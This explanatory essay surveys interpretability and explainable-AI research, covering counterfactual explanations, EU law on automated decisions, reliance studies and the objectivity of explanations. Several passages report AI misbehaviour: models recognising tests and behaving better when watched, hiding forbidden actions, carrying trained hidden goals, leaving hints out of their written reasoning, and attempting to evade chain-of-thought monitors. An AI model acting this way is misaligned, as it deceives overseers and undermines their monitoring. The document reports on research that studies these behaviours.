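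Looking inside the network was more useful in a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of 0% on the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction of activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders gave no better results than this simple steering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering itself caused some of the failures. They doubt this happened here, but an engineer who relies on the 8% figure needs to rule it out, because she has to know what else her intervention changed.

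Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey puts more weight on what developers now need. Developers have usually looked for problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could catch some of the thinking missing from the text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

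Models have also caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did, which is a narrower question than how the whole network works. Lindsey thinks interpretability is well suited to answering it.

The teams differ on how closely practical tasks should guide research. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Lindsey's team prefers to explore an interesting behaviour freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. But both teams have changed which questions they most want to answer. A scientist with no deadline could accept all their evidence and still want a complete account of the mechanism. One comment on DeepMind's post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and might have achieved less if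 told to choose work that would be useful within ten years. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

### When a better score replaces understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more directly to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The new approach compares methods that look inside a network, which require a lot of resources, with less demanding methods that do not. The methods that survive will be those that win this comparison, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. The post argues that researchers cannot judge methods by both understanding and practical success, because practical success will displace understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as failing on both measures. Nobody can trace which part of the network's activity produced a given sentence, and the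 tool may fabricate the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues recognise the danger of optimising for a score. They imagine a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark where every lying model does this, yet miss every model that deceives more carefully.

They answer that a practical task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. A team with a false explanation would name the wrong goal. Even a simple prediction about what an intervention will do can serve as a proxy task, if it could turn out to be wrong. Such tests also corrected their own beliefs about autoencoders, which months of better reconstruction scores had not done.

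This reply works only if people cannot do the task without the understanding it is meant to test. In the hidden-goal experiment, the teams could search the training data, and a small part of it was obviously suspicious. Nanda, Engels and colleagues admit that some solutions amounted to sophisticated text search. Agents later succeeded without the training data, which is better evidence that a tool can reveal something about the model itself.

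The choice of task matters as much in the loan model. If the bank scored a repair by how many of the hundred applicants get the decision their income calls for, deleting h1 would raise the score from 95 to 97, even though 51 decisions would still depend on postcode.

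## What operators, affected people, auditors and scientific users ask

A refused applicant wants to know what counted against her, an employee wants to know when to overrule the loan model's score, and a regulator wants to know how the model treats thousands of people. The bank's customers, staff and regulators cannot edit the model's weights, so they have little direct use for an engineering explanation, and most of them don't need a mechanistic one either. A scientist may be interested in a network only for what she can learn from it about the weather or a disease.

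### What would have changed the decision

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications, many of them from psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another, even if the person asking never mentions the alternatives. They are also selective, because people expect to hear only one or two of the many causes, often an unusual one or one that somebody could have controlled.

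Miller imagines a program that identifies small animals in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also have different eyes and wings, but the user doesn't need to hear that. A good causal explanation for an ordinary user therefore leaves out most of the causes, so whoever chooses which ones to mention has a lot of power. A bank that says it turned down an applicant because of her income may be telling the truth while hiding that her place of birth also counted against her.

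A counterfactual explanation makes the selection by a rule. It gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wanted. The search increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies:

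d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people from the median person.

Suppose a model gives one point for every €1,000 of income and four points for every year in the current job, and approves a loan for anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has had her job for two years gets 38. She could make up the missing 12 points with €12,000 more income or three more years in the job. If the MAD is €10,000 for income and four years for time in the job, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 12/10 = 1.2 and 3/4 = 0.75. The change in job time is smaller, so the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for five years. Without the division, the result would depend on the units, since 12 (thousand euros) is more than 3 (years) but less than 36 (months).

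### What a person can change

This applicant now knows what would have changed the decision, but all she can do about it is wait. The other option, earning €12,000 more, may not work either. If she gets the higher salary by changing jobs, her time in the job goes back to zero, her score is 42 and the model refuses her again. In a new job, she would need to earn €50,000.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu search only among the actions open to a person, and look for the one that costs her least:

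minimise cost(a), over the actions a she can take, such that f(x + a) = approve

This rules out advice such as becoming younger, but it still treats the inputs as if she could change each one separately. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) gives an example where one change causes another. A bank approves people whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 would seem to need a salary of $100,000. But if she saves 30% of any extra salary, $85,000 is enough, because her savings then rise to $28,000. To give her this advice, the bank has to know how salaries affect savings, which nobody can learn from the model.

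Limiting an explanation to what a person can change can also hide grounds for contesting the decision. If a model penalises a foreign place of birth, the explanation will leave this out because the applicant can't change where she was born, even though she needs to know about it to challenge the decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result in future, but the best explanation for contesting one decision may be useless for changing the next.

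*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) lists several questions of this kind separately. Besides "Why?" and "Why not?", people may ask how to get a certain result ("How to be that?") or what they could change without losing the result they have ("How to still be this?"). A customer with a loan might ask how far her income could fall before the bank refused to renew it. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should include its scope. If an applicant's salary was decisive only because her other debts were within a certain range, she should know that before she takes on another debt.

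### What European law requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A case from Vienna has made the meaning of this phrase much clearer. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

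The Austrian court asked an expert what the firm should have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the firm would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule.

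In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

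The judges based what CK should receive on what she needs it for. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that added complexity may make an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. Even if they are right, and the formula would explain CK's score, the judgment entitles her to an explanation she can use.

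The expert's list would have been better for checking whether the firm was telling the truth. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that a different address would have changed the result, she could not easily check this. The words "actually applied" make a false account unlawful, but they don't help her detect one. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Someone other than the customer may therefore have to check the company's account.

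Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on most "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by a machine. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies, points out that the new right also applies when a human uses a system's output to make the decision. If a loan officer relies on a credit score, the lender might have to explain both what the score contributed and why the officer followed it.

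Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027. Since the right to an explanation depends on that classification, people probably can't rely on it before then. Even afterwards, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old loan model may never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though they would still have their GDPR rights.

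### Whether explanations help people who use the output

An employee who acts on a model's output mainly needs to know when it is wrong. This calls for a predictive explanation, but people who can predict a model's output can't necessarily predict its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's inputs and weights were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

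Medical staff may not notice a model's mistakes even when an explanation points to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Some also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps often highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bone, which should have been a warning.

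| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 percentage points |

The heatmaps seem to have helped slightly in both cases, but the difference for the biased models could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who saw those models' heatmaps still did much worse than they would have without any AI.

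The wider evidence is similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks and explanations, so some kinds of explanation may still help.

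Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they saw an explanation, because following the proposed route was much less work than finding one. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes. A doctor can see from a heatmap over the ribs that something may be wrong with the prediction, but she still has to make the diagnosis.

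In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered questions with the help of a language model. They report that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An operator may therefore learn more from a source she can open than from further explanation.

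### The reasoning that users see

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint made a model switch to the answer it suggested, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

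This kind of test exaggerates the problem for harder tasks. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a harmful task required written reasoning, the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from another model that read their reasoning. So an operator has more reason to trust the written steps of a long calculation than a model's stated reasons for preferring one job applicant to another. This advantage may shrink. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

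Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. The models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions with a plausible argument each time, so someone who read only one of the arguments could not have noticed the problem. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically for 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

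### Why auditors ask about many cases

*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares this problem to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away out of prejudice but blames his clothes. The guest can't tell that this is a lie, but someone who watches the door all evening may see the bouncer admit another guest in the same clothes. Similarly, a company that keeps its model secret can always give one customer a false explanation that fits everything she knows, but two customers may expose it by comparing their explanations.

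Accurate explanations of individual decisions can fail to show a pattern across a group. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined a tool that predicts whether defendants in Florida will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. An accurate explanation of what raised each defendant's score would not have included these percentages. Auditors need causal explanations that cover whole groups, such as how the results would change if only everyone's place of birth were different. They also need to know how often the model is wrong about each group, which depends on what people later did as well as on the model.

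To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them, but companies often lack data on attributes such as ethnicity or are not allowed to use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* eases this restriction. The AI Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to other kinds of AI system, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. An explanation method that uses only a model's inputs would not replace this data.

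Auditors can't rely only on the explanations a company supplies, even if a standard tool produced them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that classified real people by race alone but used a harmless input for the artificially altered records that LIME creates. LIME bases its explanations mostly on the classifier's outputs for those altered records, so the explanations pointed to the harmless input rather than race.

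Winikoff and colleagues therefore want auditors to ask how reliable a system's explanations are, and why. They most trust explanations taken directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did. If an explanation comes from a surrogate, auditors can vary the supposed reasons in hypothetical cases and check whether the system's behaviour changes. This test would expose Slack and colleagues' classifier only if the hypothetical cases resembled data about real people.

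Access to the system and its developers can matter more than any ready-made explanation. The EU's AI Office can now order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain them. It mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. National authorities would normally be responsible for a bank's loan model.

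### Explanations for insiders, and records for several readers

In practice, most explanations have gone to engineers, who needed outside help least. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations, found that most explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model, not the people affected by it. The interviews are now old, and the GDPR judgment gives companies a stronger reason to explain decisions to customers, but many newer tools still serve developers. For instance, natural language autoencoders helped Claude's developers find the cause of its unexpected Russian replies.

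People don't stay in the roles that Tomsett and colleagues list, so a company that prepares a separate explanation for each role may not meet their needs. A doctor who usually just wants to know whether to follow a diagnosis may start to ask an auditor's questions after seeing three similar mistakes. Winikoff and colleagues describe interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles not their own. Interviewees wanted general accounts of a system, including its biases and limits, as well as explanations of particular cases, and sometimes wanted the general accounts to refer to those cases. They also valued contact with the developers and with practitioners they trusted.

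*Explanation for Whom?* recommends keeping one record of a decision, rather than giving a single best explanation or a separate one for each audience. The record gives each of several legitimate questions about the decision its own marked answer, and it shows where the answers diverge instead of merging them into one verdict. The paper calls this property hospitality.

In CK's case, such a record could state which changes to her data would have given her the contract, show an expert the steps from her data to the score, and give an auditor a comparison of her score with those of similar people. If the firm's statement about equal weighting did not match the calculation, a reader could see the conflict because the record would contain both, whereas readers of separate documents might each see only one.

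A shared record would also suit people who change roles, because they could move from one answer to another without asking for a new document. But it would have to comply with the rules on trade secrets and other people's data. CK might be allowed to read only some of the entries, and she would then depend on an authority to notice any conflict between those entries and the rest. The record would need to make clear which question each entry answers. Otherwise, she might mistake a comparison with similar customers for advice on how to get a contract.

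### Learning about the world from a network

Some scientists use a network to learn about the world, for example to understand a disease. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they want to understand, usually limits them more than ignorance of how the model works.

Sullivan starts with Schelling's model of segregation, which can run on a computer, in any programming language, or as coins on a chequerboard. Someone who wants to understand segregation can ignore these details and the movements of any particular coin, but needs to know whether real people move house because of preferences like those in the model. When Schelling published the model, nobody had shown that they do, so it explained only how segregation could arise. Studies about twenty years later gave it limited support,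 and only then could it help to explain why real cities are segregated, although the model itself hadn't changed.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. It shows that such predictions are possible, but not why a particular patient becomes ill. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups. This suggests that it relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on signs of disease.
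- Another network tells skin cancer from harmless moles in photographs. Medical research has already established that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help doctors understand and explain why they should remove a particular mole for testing. Its developers trained it mostly on white skin, so this applies only to some patients.
- A third network judged from photographs on dating sites whether people described themselves as gay or straight. With five photographs of each person, it picked the right one of two people 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which hormones before birth don't explain.

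If the networks are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must account for the difference. The comparison is persuasive, but knowledge of the network still matters. We can criticise the third network's developers only because we know something about which features it used. Sullivan accepts that scientists need a general idea of how a network works, and recommends methods that show, for instance, whether it tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Scientists can therefore often do without a mechanistic explanation, but they still need a causal explanation of which input properties affect the output.

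### Whether the network contains an explanation

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, requires more for understanding than Sullivan does. He imagines a scientist who trains a network to forecast the weather, knows little about how it works, and correctly predicts a thunderstorm with it. To understand why the thunderstorm happened, she would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She would also have to accept it with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it, such as what would have happened in drier air.

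We can write the network's prediction as an argument:

1. At an earlier time, temperature, air pressure and other variables had certain values.
2. The later weather depends on those values in the way the network's function f says.
3. Therefore, a thunderstorm will occur.

The second step contains no recognisable law of nature, cause or mechanism. It might be possible to break f down into steps that do, in which case the network contains an explanation, but the scientist usually can't tell. So she has no explanation she could accept or use, even if every forecast is right.

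Like a neural network, a traditional computer simulation of the weather may involve too many calculations for anyone to follow. But its programmers know that it contains the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid flow, because they put them there. Beisbart concludes that the real problem is the lack of a description of what the network does in terms of the weather, rather than the number of steps. The scientist can describe it only in terms of neurons and weights.

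Researchers have occasionally found a law of nature inside a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the movements of planets and moons, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result is still impressive because the network worked out a force law for many bodies that all affect each other, but it doesn't show that scientists can expect to find explanations in networks trained without such knowledge.

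Beisbart thinks that not knowing whether a network contains an explanation is a different problem from Sullivan's link uncertainty. There is very strong evidence that the network that recognises skin cancer tracks a real correlation. This evidence reduces link uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the network contains an explanation of why the correlation exists. If a network does contain a possible explanation, scientists still have to find out whether it is the true one, and Beisbart allows that this question may be part of link uncertainty. The skin-cancer network can help explain why a doctor should test a mole, but not why the mole became cancerous. Sullivan and Beisbart disagree partly because they have different things in mind for scientists to explain.

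Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a random forest, another kind of machine learning model, which they had trained on climate data. The model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its inputs included the human influence on the climate. This suggests that human activity is a cause of the rise, and they didn't have to trace the model's internal steps to reach this conclusion.

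The method works only if the input isn't a proxy for something the data leave out. Suppose a model predicts a disease from the number of tests a doctor has ordered. Reducing that number would lower the predicted risk, but ordering fewer tests would not make anyone healthier. Scientists must already know a good deal about the subject to rule out mistakes like this. Even when they succeed, they have found a cause rather than a full explanation. The climate model gave evidence that human emissions warm the planet, but explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat takes physics.

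## Does dependence on the question make explanation subjective?

If people's purposes decide what they need to be told about a network, it can seem that an explanation is just whatever the listener wants to hear. That conclusion confuses three claims:

- The right answer depends on the question.
- The right answer depends on who is asking.
- Whatever satisfies the person asking is an explanation.

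The argument that opacity depends on the question supports only the claim about questions. Someone who accepts a false answer still lacks the facts that would answer her question, however satisfied she feels. Suppose two refused applicants, both with low incomes and unfavoured postcodes, ask whether the original loan model would have approved them if they had earned more. One hopes it would, and the other hopes it wouldn't because she is preparing a complaint about postcodes, but the answer is no for both.

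Who is asking matters in two ways. People with different purposes usually ask different questions, so they need different explanations. Räz also points out that an expert and a layperson can ask the same question and still need different explanations, because the layperson can't follow the expert's. In that case, the listener affects only which of the true answers is useful.

### Whether anything can explain anything

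Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions may seem to make satisfaction a test of explanation again. On his account, an answer A is relevant if it bears the relevance relation R to the topic P and the contrast class X. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that the formal theory puts no limit on R, so any true statement could explain any other.

It is easy to do this with the loan model. Let P be "the model refused applicant 12", let X contain refusal and approval, and let A be "applicant 12 applied on a Tuesday". Now choose a relation that holds in this one case and no other:

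R = {⟨A, ⟨P, X⟩⟩}

"The model refused her, rather than approving her, because she applied on a Tuesday" is now a relevant answer, and no other statement is.

Nobody would ask that question, but Kitcher and Salmon also give one that an astrologer might ask: why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, if R is the influence of the stars? A true description of the sky on that date would be relevant, and astrological theory might even let us derive the date of his death from it.

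Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with a reply they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science does not include the influence of the stars, so he would reject the astrologer's question without having to judge its answers. Kitcher and Salmon quote this passage but treat it as a limit on answers and overlook that it also rules out questions. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context in the theory.

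This also deals with the Tuesday answer, but it makes relevance depend on what scientists accept, and scientists can be wrong. Salmon wanted something firmer, so he took from Peter Railton the idea of an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything objectively relevant to an event. A person's interests only determine which passages to select from it. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we can know what this text contains only through current science, so people who believe in such a text will accept and reject the same explanations as people who don't. In one of their examples, Jane says that a man developed lung cancer, unlike others in his group, because he smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking is irrelevant, but only because a tarot reader told him so. That doesn't entitle him to reject the question, only to say that he doesn't know the answer.

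With neural networks, we depend less on accepted theory because we can often test relevance directly. If someone says that the model refused an applicant because it was Tuesday, the bank can test this by submitting the same form on Wednesday. Neither the applicant nor the scientific community decides the result. Räz similarly argues that when people ask for the smallest change to their data that would reverse a decision, the answer has to draw on where the model's boundary between approval and refusal lies, whatever the context. Whether a factor justifies a refusal is harder to settle, because no such experiment can show it.

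### Two threats to objectivity

Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations in machine learning: they may depend too much on the individual, and they may not be true. Both arise because an explanation is no use unless people can grasp it.

Explanations would be truly subjective if each person decided for herself whether she had grasped them. Räz contrasts this with science, where the community decides what counts as graspable, though its members can disagree and the whole community can be wrong. We can also test whether a person has grasped an explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but were hardly any better at predicting its answers.

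The threat to truth is harder to remove. A complete history of one output, including the whole model, its training data and every step of its training, would be true, but nobody could take it in. People therefore have to leave facts out or introduce idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make an explanation easier to grasp. A bank's simplified explanation may mislead a customer unless the bank tells her how it differs from the full one, but then she may again have too much to take in. An expert could guide her through the differences that matter for her purposes, but this would cost far more. Räz wants people at least to label their idealisations, and warns that the labels often disappear when others repeat the explanation.

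### When a simplification is acceptable

Some critics think these distortions disqualify surrogates such as LIME. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should therefore stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth and commonly uses idealisations.

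The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature, and R a constant. The law leaves out the space molecules take up and the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, it gives a pressure within 1% of that from the van der Waals equation, which includes both effects. If we compress the gas to a fiftieth of its volume at the same temperature, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. A student who knows roughly where the law stops working has learned something true about gases. Defenders of LIME can say the same about its explanations. A weight of zero for some input may be literally false, but the reader can learn from it that the input hardly matters in cases like this one.

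Other distortions do harm. *SIDEs* describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To reduce computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the 5 km limit was later dropped.

The false assumptions about molecules barely affect the pressure that someone wants to predict, but the 5 km limit distorted the comparison between roads and farms. A simplification is acceptable if it leaves the answer to the question approximately right, whether or not the person asking is happy with it. By this standard, "approve if income is high" is acceptable for a manager who wants to forecast the number of loans, but not for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

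*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets two conditions for using post-hoc explanations in science. Researchers have to acknowledge that the explanations are approximations and test them rigorously against evidence.

Models that need no approximate explanation would be better still. Räz cites results suggesting that, for data in tables, models simple enough to understand can predict about as well as opaque ones, and thinks we should prefer them if so. Language models are a harder case. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters that scores each possible word by adding up contributions from concepts, many of them labelled. The sum is exact, so a list of the contributions is not an approximation. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained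 with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the sum covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the network detects concepts. Some of each score also comes from a part without labels.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can get convincing explanations even from networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that its saliency maps, which are heatmaps of images, could still look plausible.

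Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a word was represented by new random numbers each time it occurred. In the smallest model, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

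In the random networks, the features tended to respond to one or a few words, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something of value in trained networks.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained networks but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction of activity had to stay close to a random starting direction.

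| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing what activates a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58. A test on artificial data is more worrying, because the researchers knew the 3,200 features they had built the data from. In the more realistic version, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

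Méloux and colleagues propose a test to catch such mistakes. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and count the number k of random networks on which it does at least as well. They then calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means the result would be unusual for a random network. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it can still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

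They tried this with probes on BERT. A probe for whether a film review was favourable clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones at any layer. A probe for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. A probe for the location of places, run on a small Pythia model, did better. The numerical codes for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept more of the information, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

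The probe's result on a random BERT is correct. The network's activity carries information about whether a review is favourable, since different words still produce different activity. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the little that a random network does, such as preserving structure in its input. The mistake is to use such results to answer a different question, about what a network learned in training. To answer that, we have to compare the trained network with random ones, not just with chance.

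### The best explanation for a fixed question

Méloux and colleagues accept that people can choose which questions matter, what form an explanation may take, and how to measure error. But they argue that once someone has made these choices, finding the best explanation becomes "an objective inference problem". If the bank's lawyer and the applicant's lawyer both check the clerk's rule, "approve if income is high", they will agree on how well it predicts decisions and how badly it predicts the effects of changes. They can still disagree about which result matters more.

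This reply refutes the idea that satisfaction is enough, but the best explanation may still be a bad one. Suppose the bank allows only rules that mention income or no input at all, and asks which changes would reverse a decision. The best rules are "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", which tie. Both imply that changing an applicant's income or postcode would never reverse a decision. That is right about income but wrong about postcode, so both rules are wrong half the time. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the remaining error as well as which explanation ranked first.

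Several explanations can also tie. Researchers should then report all of them, because picking one would be arbitrary. The tie is a fact about the network and the questions asked. If it arises because researchers have allowed too many forms of explanation, they can break it by allowing fewer. If it arises because the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, they need to ask more questions, especially about interventions.

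### Who chooses the questions

A bank that wants to hide its use of postcodes can use this freedom to ask only about ordinary decisions and allow only rules that don't mention postcodes. The income rule then has the highest fidelity, at 95%, and every number in the bank's report is correct. If the bank also leaves out the five applicants who don't fit the rule, the fidelity rises to 100%.

Méloux and colleagues admit that their scheme doesn't prevent this. They ask only that researchers state their choices, so that readers can see when someone has restricted the candidates and treat the restriction as an assumption. The postcode rule is still perfect when the five applicants are left out, so the bank can exclude it only by openly ruling out postcodes.

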